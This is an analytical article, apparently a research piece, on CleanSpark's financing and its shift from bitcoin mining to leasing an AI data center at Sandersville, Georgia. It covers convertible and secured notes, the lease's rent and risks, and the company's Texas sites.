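CleanSpark next used the money to repay more than $200 million it had borrowed against its bitcoin. That left about $420 million, or 37% of the proceeds, for land, power and data centers. Management later estimated that Sandersville alone would cost $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion, so the remaining cash would cover about a fifth to a quarter of it. CleanSpark could draw on the repaid credit lines again, but it would still need to borrow for its first data center.

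### Who gains at which share price

Each $1,000 of notes converts into 52.1832 shares, which gives a conversion price of $19.16 a share. That is 27.5% above the $15.03 a share that CleanSpark paid in the buyback. In total, the notes convert into 60.0 million shares.

The holders can generally convert only under certain conditions until August 2031, and freely after that. If they convert, CleanSpark chooses whether to pay them in shares, cash or both. The table shows what they would receive at different share prices. In the last column, the company repays the original $1.15 billion in cash and pays only the holders' gain in new shares.

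| Share price | Value of 60.0 million shares | Holders receive | Holders' gain | New shares if the principal is repaid in cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | $0.60 billion | $1.15 billion | None | None |
| $15.03 | $0.90 billion | $1.15 billion | None | None |
| $19.16 | $1.15 billion | $1.15 billion | None | None |
| $25.00 | $1.50 billion | $1.50 billion | $0.35 billion | 14.0 million |
| $40.00 | $2.40 billion | $2.40 billion | $1.25 billion | 31.3 million |

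If the shares stay below $19.16, the noteholders get their money back in 2032 but earn no interest for more than six years. Cipher, another miner, was paying 6.125% on a bond in early 2026. At that rate, $1.15 billion would cost about $70 million a year, or $440 million over the life of the notes. CleanSpark would probably have paid more, because Cipher's bond was backed by a data center lease and CleanSpark had no tenant yet. If the shares do poorly, CleanSpark's shareholders keep the interest saved. Hedge funds that hold the notes and bet against the shares may still make money on the two positions together.

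The company would then have to find $1.15 billion in cash or borrow it again. A share price still below $19.16 in 2032 could mean that its data centers have disappointed, which would make lenders less willing to lend again. The holders can also demand early repayment after a "fundamental change", which in such contracts usually includes a takeover.

If the share price rises above $19.16, existing shareholders give up part of their gain to the noteholders. At $25 that costs them about $350 million, less than the interest saved at Cipher's rate, but at $40 it costs $1.25 billion. From 20 February 2029, CleanSpark can redeem the notes at their original value if the shares have traded at $24.91 or more on 20 of the previous 30 trading days. The holders would then convert, since the shares would be worth more than the cash, and the company would be free of the debt three years early.

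CleanSpark bought back 30.6 million shares at $15.03 each. The stock closed at $11.98 on the day the note sale was completed, according to *CleanSpark Completes Upsized $1.15 Billion Convertible Notes Offering To Support Expansion* (Shen, 2025). At that price, the buyback would have cost about $93 million less. The remaining shareholders bore this paper loss, which the investors who sold had avoided.

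### "Dilution is not a strategy"

When a company issues new shares, it dilutes existing ones, so each represents a smaller part of the business. On the February 2026 call, transcribed by S&P Global Market Intelligence, Schultz and Vecchiarelli both said that "dilution is not a strategy, discipline is". Vecchiarelli added that the number of shares had fallen by almost 20% in 15 months and that CleanSpark had sold no new shares to investors in that time.

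That was a fair description of the share count so far. CleanSpark issued some shares in other ways, including as part of the payment for the Sealy land and as awards to Bradford, but it bought back many more. The claim leaves out the shares CleanSpark may owe to its noteholders.

CleanSpark bought back 10.9% of its shares, which implies that the number outstanding fell from about 281 million to 250 million. If CleanSpark converted all the 2025 notes into shares, the total would rise to 310 million, about 10% more than before the deal. The former noteholders would own 19% of the company.

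The dilution would come from the $690 million of notes that did not pay for the buyback, which convert into 36.0 million shares. The other $460 million converts into 24.0 million, fewer than the 30.6 million that CleanSpark bought back. Raising $690 million by selling shares at $15.03 would have taken 45.9 million shares and diluted shareholders at once, whatever happened to the price later.

CleanSpark could further limit the number of new shares by repaying the notes' principal in cash. It would then issue more shares than it bought back only if the share price rose above about $39. But it would need $1.15 billion in cash when it may also be paying for several data centers.

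The $650 million of older notes, due in 2030, could add another 26 million shares at the effective conversion price of $24.66 that Vecchiarelli gave in May 2025. "Effective" usually means that a company has bought options to offset dilution below that price. CleanSpark mentioned no such protection when it announced the terms of the 2025 notes, so dilution from those notes starts at $19.16.

In November 2025, issuing the notes was a cheaper way to raise money than selling shares, and the company may never have to issue new shares for them. But if the AI strategy succeeds and the share price rises far enough, the notes will dilute shareholders' stakes.

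### Management's timetable for a first lease

On the results call on 25 November 2025, one analyst pointed out that some other miners had been promising AI leases for a year without signing any. Reginald Smith of JPMorgan asked Schultz whether he would be satisfied if CleanSpark took a year to find a tenant, roughly as long as Cipher had needed after buying a Texas site.

Schultz said investors would see a lease "much quicker than a year". He said two prospective tenants wanted to sign by the end of December, though he wouldn't promise that either would, and neither did. In February he said there was a clear front-runner for Sandersville, and that the prospective tenant's staff were already working with CleanSpark's on the layout. He blamed the wait on negotiations over late delivery, which had exposed other miners to heavy penalties.

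CleanSpark announced the Sandersville lease on 14 July 2026, according to The Block's *CleanSpark signs $6.6 billion, 20-year data center lease with unnamed global tech* (2026). That was less than eight months after the call and less than nine months after the change of strategy, so Schultz kept his promise.

The comparison with Cipher is less favorable to CleanSpark than it looks, because CleanSpark had owned the Sandersville mine for three years, and the power was already on, when it began looking for an AI tenant. Sealy is closer to Cipher's case, since CleanSpark bought it as undeveloped land. More than a year later, CleanSpark still had no lease there.

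Management also got the type of tenant it wanted. In February, Schultz wanted to sign directly with a hyperscaler instead of a neocloud, one of the newer companies that rent out AI computing and often have weaker credit. The Sandersville tenant, which CleanSpark has not named, is a global technology company with a high investment-grade credit rating.

On the November call, Schultz said Sandersville could support 200 MW of critical IT load, but the lease covers 175 MW. He also estimated that an AI data center costs about $10 million per megawatt, ten times as much as a mine. By August 2026, management expected $10 million to $12 million. Each extra $1 million per megawatt adds $175 million to the cost of Sandersville, which is more than 40% of the cash CleanSpark had left from the notes.

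## Sandersville: from Bitcoin mine to a 20-year lease

Sandersville is a small city in Georgia, roughly halfway between Macon and Augusta. CleanSpark's mine there covers 40 acres and has its own substation, which can deliver nearly 250 MW. The site could support 2.4 EH/s when CleanSpark took it over in 2022. By August 2026 it was running at 11 EH/s, more than a fifth of the company's hashrate.

Schultz said on the August call that the tenant wanted Sandersville first because the power was already on, so a data hall could open there in the fourth quarter of 2027 (transcript by S&P Global Market Intelligence).

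CleanSpark is building on a separate 122-acre plot nearby, which it bought in early 2026, so it can keep the mine open during construction. Another 15 months of mining at Sandersville would earn nearly $60 million before overheads at the profit margins of spring 2026, but nothing at December's Bitcoin price.

The drawback of a separate plot is that CleanSpark has to run a power line to it from the substation, which requires easements, or rights to cross other people's land. Schultz said the community had helped the company buy the plot and had offered to help with the easements.

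### How CleanSpark and the tenant chose each other

CleanSpark offered three sites, Sandersville in Georgia and Sealy and Brazoria in Texas, through a virtual data room, an online folder where possible tenants can study a property's documents. Schultz said he was surprised that the companies he invited asked for all three. He is the only source for this, though the eventual tenant did take exclusivity over the Texas land when it leased Sandersville. It let the exclusivity run out without signing a lease in Texas.

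In February 2026, Schultz said the candidates for the lease included "multiple trillion-dollar balance sheet companies", according to MarketBeat. He presumably meant companies with market values above a trillion dollars, of which there are few. He already had a front-runner, and CleanSpark was designing the substation, cooling and campus layout to suit that company. Management acknowledged that these choices were hard to reverse.

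Designing for one company before it had signed was a risk, but CleanSpark kept the cost low. In May, Vecchiarelli said the company had put about $200 million into Sandersville, including the mining machines. New spending was only "millions, not tens of millions of dollars", for work such as clearing trees and moving earth, according to Barchart's *CleanSpark Q2 Earnings Call Highlights*. He wanted a signed lease before committing more.

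CleanSpark also hired the tenant's preferred contractor to manage engineering, purchasing and construction. Schultz said this firm makes many of the electrical and cooling parts itself and has built for the tenant before. The firm is probably not Submer, because CleanSpark already knew Submer and Schultz said CleanSpark met this firm through an introduction.

CleanSpark pressed for a triple-net lease in the negotiations. Schultz argued that the headline rent matters less when the landlord keeps all of it. He said a landlord keeps 80% to 85% of the rent under what he called a "modified gross" lease, in which the landlord pays some of the running costs. Such a landlord would have to charge between $388 million and $413 million a year to keep $330 million, and would bear the risk that its costs rise faster than the rent.

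### What each side has to provide

CleanSpark (2026) announced the lease on 14 July 2026. It covers 175 MW of critical IT load for 20 years, with two five-year extension options. CleanSpark expects to deliver the first hall in the fourth quarter of 2027 and the rest by early 2028, according to Quartr's *CleanSpark (CLSK) Investor update summary* (2026).

CleanSpark has to build the power line from the substation, the shell of the data center, and its electrical and cooling systems. The tenant is responsible for the "white space", the floor where the computers stand, though CleanSpark has agreed to do some of the tenant's fit-out work on top of the original lease. Schultz did not give the cost of this work or say how the tenant would pay for it.

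After the handover, the tenant runs the building. "We're not tasked with cutting the grass or changing light bulbs," Schultz said. The tenant also pays for major replacements, which matters more because cooling equipment and backup batteries can wear out well before a 20-year lease ends and are expensive to replace in a building this size.

CleanSpark's unnamed tenant will use the site for a range of computing work. When an analyst asked in August when investors would learn the tenant's name, Schultz gave no date. He said the tenant wanted to stay anonymous and that the data center would contain proprietary technology. Shareholders therefore can't check the tenant's credit rating, on which much of the lease's value depends, although lenders normally can under a confidentiality agreement.

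### Late delivery, termination and guarantees

In February, Schultz had criticized the penalties for late delivery in other miners' leases, but CleanSpark's lease has penalties too. In the risks listed at the end of its July release, the company warned that missing the lease's milestones, which include raising the money for the project and finishing construction, could lead to "rent abatements and/or termination of the lease agreement". An abatement is a reduction or suspension of rent.

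The release does not give dates for the milestones, amounts for the abatements or any grace period. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether CleanSpark got better terms than the miners that signed earlier, as Schultz said a latecomer would.

Termination would be the worst outcome for CleanSpark, which would be left with an unfinished building designed for another company. Schultz is confident he could find a new tenant for any of the company's large sites at a higher rent. But a new tenant might want different cooling or a different layout, and those changes would take time and money.

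Even without a penalty, each month's delay to the whole site would postpone about $20 million of income, based on the first-year rent estimated below. CleanSpark might have to bear that cost even if the tenant's preferred contractor caused the delay. The company lists equipment supply, regulatory approvals and its dependence on an outside developer among the risks.

Another listed risk is a power interruption after the building is finished. Sudock said CleanSpark would not have to maintain the substation or the power line, but he did not say whether the tenant could withhold rent during a long power failure. The release also does not state whether the tenant can leave early once it has moved in.

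The lease has no "credit wrapper", a promise by a stronger company to pay the rent if the tenant doesn't. Such a promise is useful when the tenant is young or has weak credit, and the guarantor may want shares in the landlord in return. Schultz said the tenant was strong enough not to need one, so CleanSpark didn't give away any shares.

The tenant relies on CleanSpark to finish the building. The landlord is probably a subsidiary, because Davis Polk's *CleanSpark 175 MW, $6.6 billion data center development lease agreement* describes the law firm's client as "an affiliate of CleanSpark". Companies often put a project into a subsidiary so that its lenders have a claim on that project alone. Tenants and lenders in such deals commonly ask the parent to guarantee completion, but CleanSpark's release does not mention a guarantee.

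### The rent year by year

CleanSpark expects rent of $6.6 billion over 20 years, an average of $330 million a year. That is $1.89 million a year for each of the 175 critical megawatts, or $157 per kilowatt per month, the usual unit for data center rents.

The rent rises every year, but the release does not give the rate. It can be estimated from the two extensions, which would add ten years and raise the total to $11.6 billion. Those ten years would bring in $5 billion, or $500 million a year, which is 52% more than the average for the first 20 years. The midpoints of the two periods are 15 years apart, so the implied increase is about 2.8% a year.

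An exact calculation gives a yearly rent increase of 2.9%. Because CleanSpark rounded both totals, the rate could be anywhere from 2.7% to 3.1%, so 3% is a reasonable guess. This estimate assumes the same yearly increase continues through the extensions. If the lease sets the later rent differently, the increase in the first 20 years could be higher or lower.

With a 3% escalator, the rent starts at about $246 million a year, reaches the $330 million average only in the eleventh year, and rises to $431 million in the twentieth. The first-year figure doesn't depend much on the exact rate; with a 2.5% escalator, it would be $258 million.

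The table compares the first full year with the average. It also shows the yield on cost for each, which is that figure divided by management's low or high estimate of the construction cost.

| | First full year | 20-year average |
|---|---|---|
| Rent | $246 million | $330 million |
| Per critical MW per year | $1.40 million | $1.89 million |
| Per critical kW per month | $117 | $157 |
| Yield if construction costs $1.75 billion | 14.0% | 18.9% |
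| Yield if construction costs $2.1 billion | 11.7% | 15.7% |

The first-year yield is the better guide to whether the rent can cover the interest and to what the rent will buy. If prices rise by 3% a year, rent with a 3% escalator will buy no more in later years than it does in the first.

At this rate, CleanSpark would recover its construction costs after six and a half to eight years of full rent, before interest and tax. A yield does not include the building's loss of value as it ages. If the building were worth nothing after 20 years, the project would return about 13% to 16% a year before interest and tax, assuming CleanSpark spends all the money a year before it collects the first full year's rent. The land and the grid connection would probably still be worth something.

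The $6.6 billion is also worth less today than it sounds, because most of it is due years from now. At an illustrative discount rate of 7% a year, the 20 years of rent would be worth about $3.3 billion on the day the site opened.

The $11.6 billion figure is even less certain. CleanSpark lists as a risk that the extensions may not be used, which implies that the tenant decides. With a 3% escalator, the rent in year 21 would be $444 million. The tenant would probably pay that if similar space cost more elsewhere, and otherwise leave or ask for a lower rent. CleanSpark would therefore gain little if the market were strong in the late 2040s, but could lose its tenant if it were weak.

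The lease also covers 25 MW less than Schultz had estimated in November 2025. At the same average rent, those 25 MW would have brought in another $47 million a year. CleanSpark has not explained the change, but the tenant may have wanted more backup equipment or a cooling system that uses more power.

### What the same power earns from mining

From April to June 2026, CleanSpark's mines earned $138 million in revenue, with a gross margin of 38%. Sandersville ran 11 of the company's roughly 50 EH/s, or 22%. At that quarter's rate, its share would be $121 million of revenue a year, leaving $46 million after electricity and other direct costs.

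An estimate based on June's output gives almost the same revenue. CleanSpark (2026) mined 614 bitcoin that month and received about $72,000 per coin over the quarter. At that output and price, Sandersville's share would be worth $118 million a year.

Mining has earned less since then. From July to September the company mined about 1,700 bitcoin and took in $121 million, according to CoinLab's *CleanSpark posts $987M annual loss, may sell BTC above output* (2026). At that rate, Sandersville's share falls to $106 million a year. The table also shows what the mine would earn at the record-low hashprice of 6 December, if its machines are as efficient as the rest of the fleet and electricity costs 5.6 cents per kWh.

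| Use of the Sandersville power | Revenue per year | Left after running costs |
|---|---|---|
| Mining, at April–June 2026 results | $121 million | $46 million |
| Mining, at the hashprice of 6 December 2026 | $76 million | −$10 million |
| Lease, first full year | $246 million | $246 million |
| Lease, 20-year average | $330 million | $330 million |

The comparison may slightly understate what Sandersville could earn from mining. At the fleet's average efficiency, 11 EH/s needs only about 177 MW, so either Sandersville has older machines or the mine does not use all of its power. Filling the full 250 MW with average machines would give about 15.5 EH/s. At spring earnings rates, those machines would have earned $171 million a year, with about $65 million left after direct costs. The lease would still bring in almost four times as much in its first full year.

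A bigger difference is that the lease requires a new building that will cost about $2 billion, while the mine already exists. Spread evenly over 20 years, the building costs $88 million to $105 million a year. Subtracting that from the first year's rent leaves $141 million to $158 million, about three times what the mine earned at spring prices. Interest on the construction debt would reduce that amount further.

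CleanSpark also has to stop mining at the site to collect the rent. At spring prices, the lost mining income would reduce what the lease adds to income in its first full year from $246 million to about $200 million. That is a return of 9.5% to 11.4% on the cost of the building. At December's prices, CleanSpark would lose no income by closing the mine. It plans to move the machines elsewhere, where they could earn back some of any lost income if it has cheap power for them.

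Mining can look better than leasing as a return on the money invested, but mining machines wear out or become obsolete within a few years. In the spring, the Sandersville mine was earning $46 million a year on the roughly $200 million CleanSpark had invested there, a yield of 23%. At that rate, CleanSpark would need more than four years to recover its investment, and it would have to replace some of the machines before then.

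The next halving, due in 2028 soon after CleanSpark plans to finish the data center, makes running the mine long term even less attractive. For the mine to match the first year's rent after paying for electricity, hashprice would have to be about $83. At the difficulty of late November 2026, that would require a Bitcoin price of about $190,000, more than four times the price in early December.

At Sandersville, CleanSpark is giving up the chance to gain from a sharp rise in Bitcoin's price in exchange for predictable income from a fixed rent. It keeps some of that chance through its other mines and the 13,530 bitcoin it held at the end of September.

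In February, Vecchiarelli had said in a CleanSpark release that mining "generates the cash flow", and that AI would earn money from the sites over the long term. At December's prices, the mines cannot supply much cash while the data center is under construction.

### Construction so far

By August 2026, crews had been preparing the 122-acre plot for several months. CleanSpark had also ordered and paid for all the slow-to-deliver equipment it needed to open the data center. In May it was still spending only on groundwork, so it placed most of these orders within about three months. Paying in advance secures a place in a manufacturer's queue but exposes CleanSpark to a loss if a supplier fails to deliver.

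Construction had begun by the time CleanSpark reported its annual results on 24 November, and the first hall was still due in the fourth quarter of 2027, according to CFi.CN. Baird reported that the project was fully funded.

The schedule is fast, with 14 to 18 months between signing the lease and delivering the first hall. Schultz said in February that a hyperscaler's data center takes 18 to 24 months on average. The early groundwork gives CleanSpark a head start, and prefabricated parts should help too.

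Management has not said how many halls there will be or how large the first one is. If the tenant starts paying rent on each hall when it is delivered, the site will earn much less than the full rent in late 2027. Delivering a small first hall would meet the deadline but bring in little rent.

The switch from mining to AI may also leave a gap in income. Builders normally test a data hall's power and cooling at full load before they hand it over. If the mine is using most of the site's electricity by then, CleanSpark will have to turn off some mining machines for the tests before it receives any rent for the hall. At Bitcoin's December price, turning them off would cost almost nothing.

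### The response in Sandersville

Mayor Jimmy Andrews welcomed the project in CleanSpark's July release, calling the company "a pillar of the Sandersville community". He credited it with providing stable jobs and tax revenue. Schultz went further in August and called the mine "wildly popular".

Both men have reasons to be positive, because the city gains a taxpayer and Schultz has other sites to lease. Their statements are good evidence that the city government supports the project, but weak evidence of what residents think. The help Schultz described with the land and easements is stronger evidence of support because it took some effort, though he is also the source for that.

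On the August call, Jon Hickman, an analyst at Ladenburg Thalmann, asked whether local people still supported the project. He raised the possible objection that the mine could switch off when the community needed its power, but a data center can't.

Sudock acknowledged that the utility would lose some of this flexibility. In return, he said, it would know for 20 years how much power the site would use, which would make it easier to buy electricity in advance. He also expected a data center to pay more in taxes and employ more people than a mine.

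The tax argument is plausible because the building alone will cost about $2 billion, and the tenant's computers may cost several times as much. The city and county's tax revenue will depend on any tax breaks they grant. Neither Sudock nor the release gave a figure for jobs. Data centers employ many people during construction but few afterward.

Sudock's argument about power is only partly convincing. A steady customer makes planning easier, but the utility could switch off a 250 MW mine when electricity was scarcest, on the hottest afternoons and coldest mornings. It will have to supply a 250 MW data center during those hours, and may need to buy or build more generation to do so. The data center's rates will determine whether other customers help pay for it.

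Georgia's Public Service Commission sets rates for Georgia Power, the state's largest utility, but not for city-owned utilities such as Sandersville's. If the city supplies the data center, local officials and MEAG, the city's wholesale supplier, will therefore largely decide how to share those costs.

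## How the Sandersville data center is being paid for

CleanSpark is paying for the Sandersville data center almost entirely with borrowed money. In September 2026, one of its subsidiaries sold $2.276 billion of senior secured notes, a type of bond, at 7.875% annual interest. The notes are due in 2031, according to NewsBTC's *CleanSpark Prices $2.276B Secured Notes For Sandersville Data Center* (2026). Interest comes to $179 million a year, or 73% of the estimated rent in the first full year.

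### Borrowing against one building

In project debt, a company puts a single building and its lease into a subsidiary, and the subsidiary borrows the money. The rent goes first to the lenders, and the parent receives what is left. If the subsidiary stops paying, the lenders can take the building and the lease, but they usually have no claim on the parent's other assets.

The tenant's credit rating therefore matters more than the landlord's. CleanSpark lost $987 million in the year to September 2026, so it would struggle to borrow $2.3 billion based on its own business. The Sandersville lenders can instead rely on 20 years of rent from a company with a high investment-grade rating. But the rent starts only when the building is ready, and until then the lenders depend on CleanSpark, which has never delivered an AI data center.

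The triple-net lease also makes lenders more comfortable, because the landlord has almost no running costs to pay before the interest. In the first full year, CleanSpark has the whole $246 million of rent to pay $179 million of interest. If it kept only 80% of the rent, as Schultz said some landlords do, it would have $197 million, and a rise of about a third in running costs would use up the $18 million left after interest.

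Loan-to-cost is the share of a project's cost that the owner pays with borrowed money. On the August call transcribed by S&P Global Market Intelligence, Vecchiarelli said recent deals had commonly exceeded 90%, and that CleanSpark was aiming for the same. A higher share raises the return on the company's own money. If CleanSpark paid for a $2.1 billion building without borrowing, the first full year's rent would be 11.7% of the cost. If it borrowed 90% of a $2.4 billion total that includes financing costs, it would put in $240 million of its own money and earn about $76 million after interest, a return of 31%.

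Borrowing this much also magnifies the effect of cost overruns. If the building cost 10% more than $2.1 billion, CleanSpark would need another $210 million, which would nearly double its own contribution.

### The September notes

CleanSpark (2026) proposed selling $2.227 billion of notes on 17 September. The next day, it set the final amount at $2.276 billion, $49 million more. The increase may have made up for a discount. If investors paid about 97.8 cents for each dollar of notes, the larger sale would raise the original $2.227 billion. CleanSpark may also have needed to set aside more money for interest once it knew the rate.

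The notes total more than the $1.75 billion to $2.1 billion that management estimated the building would cost. Much of the difference probably pays interest during construction, because interest on the notes is $179 million a year from the start and the tenant pays no rent until late 2027. The table assumes that the notes fund 18 months of interest and that fees are the same percentage as on CleanSpark's 2025 convertible notes.

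| | Low building cost | High building cost |
|---|---|---|
| Building | $1.75 billion | $2.10 billion |
| Interest for 18 months | $0.27 billion | $0.27 billion |
| Fees | $0.04 billion | $0.04 billion |
| Total | $2.06 billion | $2.41 billion |
| Notes as a share of the total | 111% | 94% |

The high estimate fits Vecchiarelli's target of more than 90%. The low estimate would mean CleanSpark had borrowed over $200 million more than it needed. Management therefore probably expects the building to cost close to $2.1 billion, unless the notes also fund something outside its estimate, such as the tenant's fit-out.

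Lenders may also require a reserve for interest payments. Cipher Mining (2026) used part of the proceeds from a June note sale to fund one. A reserve covering six months of interest at Sandersville would add $90 million to the total.

"Senior secured" means that the noteholders are repaid before other creditors and have a claim on particular property. In a deal like this, that property normally includes the building, the lease and the shares in the subsidiary. NewsBTC's account of CleanSpark's filing does not mention a completion guarantee, in which the parent promises to finish the building and pay for any overrun, but lenders would have good reason to want one.

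Each month of delay would add about $15 million of interest. Once any money set aside for that interest ran out, CleanSpark would have to pay it from its own funds or let the subsidiary default. CleanSpark's $204.8 million of cash at the end of September would cover almost 14 months of interest if it spent the cash on nothing else. A long delay could also let the tenant end the lease, the lenders' main protection.

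### Can the rent pay the interest?

Interest cover is a property's income divided by the interest on its debt. Sandersville's estimated net operating income (NOI) of $246 million in the first full year would cover the interest 1.37 times and leave $67 million. Management's average NOI of $330 million would cover it 1.84 times and leave $151 million.

The notes fall due long before the rent reaches that average. With a 3% escalator, rent in the fourth year would be $268 million, or 1.5 times the interest.

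The noteholders may also expect CleanSpark to repay some principal before 2031. Cipher's June notes require repayments every six months. TeraWulf agreed to similar repayments on notes for its joint venture at Abernathy, Texas, but doesn't have to start until the campus is complete. Repaying about 3% of the Sandersville notes in the first full year would take $67 million and leave nothing for CleanSpark's shareholders.

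Most of the debt will therefore still be outstanding in 2031. If full rent begins in April 2028 and the notes fall due in September 2031, the tenant will have paid about $890 million by then, of which about $630 million will have gone to interest. Even if CleanSpark used the rest to repay the notes, it would still have to refinance about $2 billion.

By then, new lenders would be financing a finished building with more than 16 years left on its lease. Discounted at the notes' coupon rate, the remaining rent would be worth about $3 billion. At a 10% rate, annual interest on the new loan would be $200 million, well below the annual rent of about $270 million. CleanSpark could probably refinance if the tenant stayed creditworthy, though a high rate would leave little for shareholders.

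### What other companies paid

In August, Schultz said CleanSpark's financing rates were favorable because its tenant had one of the highest credit ratings in the sector. The rate CleanSpark got six weeks later was higher than most rates similar companies had paid.

Cipher borrowed at the lowest interest rates. Its subsidiary Black Pearl Compute paid 6.125% in February 2026 under its contract with noteholders, the *6.125% Senior Secured Notes Due 2031 Indenture* (2026), and Cipher borrowed again at 6% in June. Core Scientific paid 7.75% on $3.3 billion in the spring, according to Cooley's *Core Scientific Prices $3.3 Billion Senior Secured Notes Offering* (2026). TeraWulf paid the same rate on $3.2 billion in October 2025, according to TheEnergyMag's *TeraWulf Prices Record $3.2B Bond Deal at 7.75%* (2025), and 7.25% for Abernathy that December.

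Applied Digital, a data center developer, borrowed at 9.25% interest to fund buildings at Ellendale, North Dakota, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in Pricing $2.35 Billion of Senior Secured Notes*. It borrowed at 6.75% for its campus at Harwood, in the same state, according to the law firm's *Lowenstein Represents Applied Digital in Pricing of $2.15 Billion*.

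The table applies each rate to CleanSpark's $2.276 billion.

| Borrower | Rate | Yearly interest for CleanSpark at this rate | Cover from first full year's rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher, June 2026 | 6.000% | $137 million | 1.80 |
| Cipher, February 2026 | 6.125% | $139 million | 1.76 |
| Applied Digital, Harwood | 6.750% | $154 million | 1.60 |
| TeraWulf, Abernathy | 7.250% | $165 million | 1.49 |
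| Core Scientific; TeraWulf, October 2025 | 7.750% | $176 million | 1.39 |
| CleanSpark | 7.875% | $179 million | 1.37 |
| Applied Digital, Ellendale | 9.250% | $211 million | 1.17 |

These rates don't account for discounts. Applied Digital sold the Ellendale notes at 97% of face value, which raises the effective cost of a five-year loan to about 10% a year. Core Scientific sold its notes at 99.25%, for an effective cost of about 7.9%.

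At Cipher's February rate, CleanSpark would pay $40 million less interest a year, and the amount left after interest in the first full year would rise from $67 million to $106 million. A strong tenant was evidently not enough to get that rate. Investors may have wanted a higher rate because CleanSpark was a first-time developer, or because they were lending such a large share of the cost.

The timing may also have hurt. In August Vecchiarelli acknowledged that spreads, the extra interest investors demand over safe government bonds, had widened in recent months. He was still confident, citing a $25 billion bond sale by Alphabet, Google's parent, that drew about $115 billion of orders. But demand for Alphabet's bonds is weak evidence of the interest rate investors would want from a subsidiary whose building is unfinished.

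Applied Digital's two rates support the idea that lenders care more about the project than about its owner. Ellendale's tenant, CoreWeave, has weaker credit than the investment-grade hyperscaler leasing Harwood. But Applied Digital sold the two sets of debt at different times, so the tenants may not explain the whole difference in rates.

### Where CleanSpark's own share came from

In August CleanSpark's managers said they had already funded the equity for Sandersville, which is the part of the project the owner pays for, and would not sell shares or equity-linked securities to raise more. They did not say where the money had come from.

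CleanSpark's share of the cost most likely comes from its November 2025 convertible notes, which left about $420 million for land, power and data centers. That would have been enough. If the building costs $2.1 billion and six months of interest is held in reserve, CleanSpark would need about $220 million beyond what the September notes provide. The company may also count its spending on land and site work toward its share, as developers often do.

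If the money came from the convertible notes, CleanSpark funded its equity in the project with debt that investors may exchange for shares. Management's promise not to use equity-linked securities would then apply only to new fundraising.

### Paper losses and cash in fiscal 2026

CleanSpark used much less cash in fiscal 2026 than the $987 million it lost, because about two-thirds of the loss came from bitcoin markdowns. Accounting rules require these markdowns when the price falls, even if the company sells no coins.

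CleanSpark lost $618 million from January to June 2026, including $396 million of markdowns. Without the markdowns, its adjusted EBITDA was about $42 million. EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, and the adjusted version also leaves out some other items, such as share awards. The quarterly figures come from Vecchiarelli's remarks in August and from Barchart.

Depreciation and the other excluded items turned that $42 million into a loss of $222 million. Depreciation doesn't use cash in the year it is recorded, but it reflects a real cost, because CleanSpark paid for its mining machines in earlier years and will have to replace them to keep mining.

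The company made a net profit of $9.8 million from July to September, although revenue was 46% lower than a year earlier, Baird reported. The profit probably came from a gain on its bitcoin, because the price had recovered to about $83,600 by the end of September, according to CoinLab.

That gain has since disappeared. The 13,530 bitcoin that CleanSpark held at the end of September were worth $1.13 billion then, but $603 million at the price on 4 December. If the price stays there until the end of the month, the company will have to record another markdown of more than $500 million. The loss would be unrealized, but the lower price would reduce the money CleanSpark could raise from those coins.

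### Does mining pay for the AI business?

"Mining funds the platform," Schultz told analysts in August, much as CleanSpark had said in February.

The company's results do not support this as a description of Sandersville. In spring 2026, CleanSpark earned about $20 million a quarter after staff and other overheads, excluding the bitcoin markdowns. At $80 million a year, it would need 26 years to pay for a $2.1 billion building, and its earnings would cover less than half of the interest on the September notes. On the same call as Schultz, Vecchiarelli said the company was selling most or all of its new bitcoin to pay operating costs.

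Mining could contribute even less at December's prices. CleanSpark's mines made a gross profit of about $52 million from April to June, which implies overheads of roughly $32 million. If the mines only broke even from December 2026 until full rent began in April 2028, CleanSpark would need about $170 million from elsewhere to cover those overheads.

Schultz's claim is more accurate for past mining, because CleanSpark kept many of the coins it mined in earlier years and can now spend them or borrow against them.

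### Using the bitcoin to raise money

CleanSpark has begun selling more bitcoin than it mines. From July to September it mined 1,708 coins and sold 2,102, according to figures cited by CoinLab. At the quarter's average mining revenue of about $71,000 per coin, the extra 394 coins brought in about $28 million. In November Vecchiarelli said the company might continue to sell slightly more than it mined, to pay for growth without new debt or shares. CFi.CN reports that it may use its coins to support AI projects and acquisitions.

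CleanSpark can also borrow against its bitcoin, and at the end of June it had $400 million available on credit lines secured this way. But at the 4 December price, that amount would be two-thirds of the value of all the bitcoin it held in September, some of which it had already pledged. Lenders usually want more collateral than that for a loan of this size and ask for additional coins when the price falls, so CleanSpark may no longer be able to borrow the full amount.

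CleanSpark also earns money from covered calls. It sells another investor the right to buy some of its bitcoin at a set price, usually above the current one, before a certain date. CleanSpark keeps the fee, called a premium, whether or not the investor buys. If bitcoin rises above the set price, the investor can still buy the coins at that price, and CleanSpark misses any gain above it.

Vecchiarelli said this strategy produced $8.6 million from April to June and $25.8 million over nine months. At that pace it would bring in $34 million a year, enough to pay 19% of the interest on the September notes. The income offsets little of CleanSpark's losses when Bitcoin falls. From January to June, the markdowns on its bitcoin were 15 times as large as the premiums it collected over the nine months.

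CleanSpark ended September with $1.3 billion of cash and bitcoin. At Bitcoin's price on 4 December, the same holdings were worth about $810 million. That is still a substantial reserve for construction problems, but a fall in Bitcoin's price reduces both the reserve and the income from mining, while the interest on the notes stays the same.

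## Sealy and Brazoria: Texas land bought for AI

CleanSpark has two sites near Houston that could together draw 885 MW, about three and a half times as much as Sandersville. It bought both for AI data centers, and neither had a tenant by early December 2026.

The first site is at Sealy, in Austin County, about 50 miles west of Houston. CleanSpark bought 271 acres there in October 2025, paying partly in shares, and has contracts for 285 MW of power. In February 2026 it expected to have 207 to 209 MW of this in the first half of 2027, according to MarketBeat's *Cleanspark Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Barchart reported that work on the substation was under way by May.

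The second site is in Brazoria County, on the coast south of Houston. CleanSpark completed the purchase in February 2026, according to Parameter. The company hoped to switch on the first 300 MW phase in the fourth quarter of 2027 or the first quarter of 2028. A second phase could add another 300 MW.

CleanSpark bought about 155 acres in Brazoria County and the right to buy about 437 adjacent acres, according to Katten, which advised on the deal. CleanSpark also acquired rights to about 306 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of power. MVA measures all the power that utility equipment must carry, including power that does no useful work, so 306 MVA typically supplies about 300 MW.

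Sources differ on the acreage at Brazoria. In August CleanSpark gave a total of 718 acres for both sites, which leaves 447 for Brazoria, while Katten's figures add up to 592. The company may not plan to buy all the land it has rights to. At the density of the new Sandersville plot, about 2 MW per acre, the first phase at Brazoria would need about 150 acres, which CleanSpark already owns. The second phase would need some of the neighboring land.

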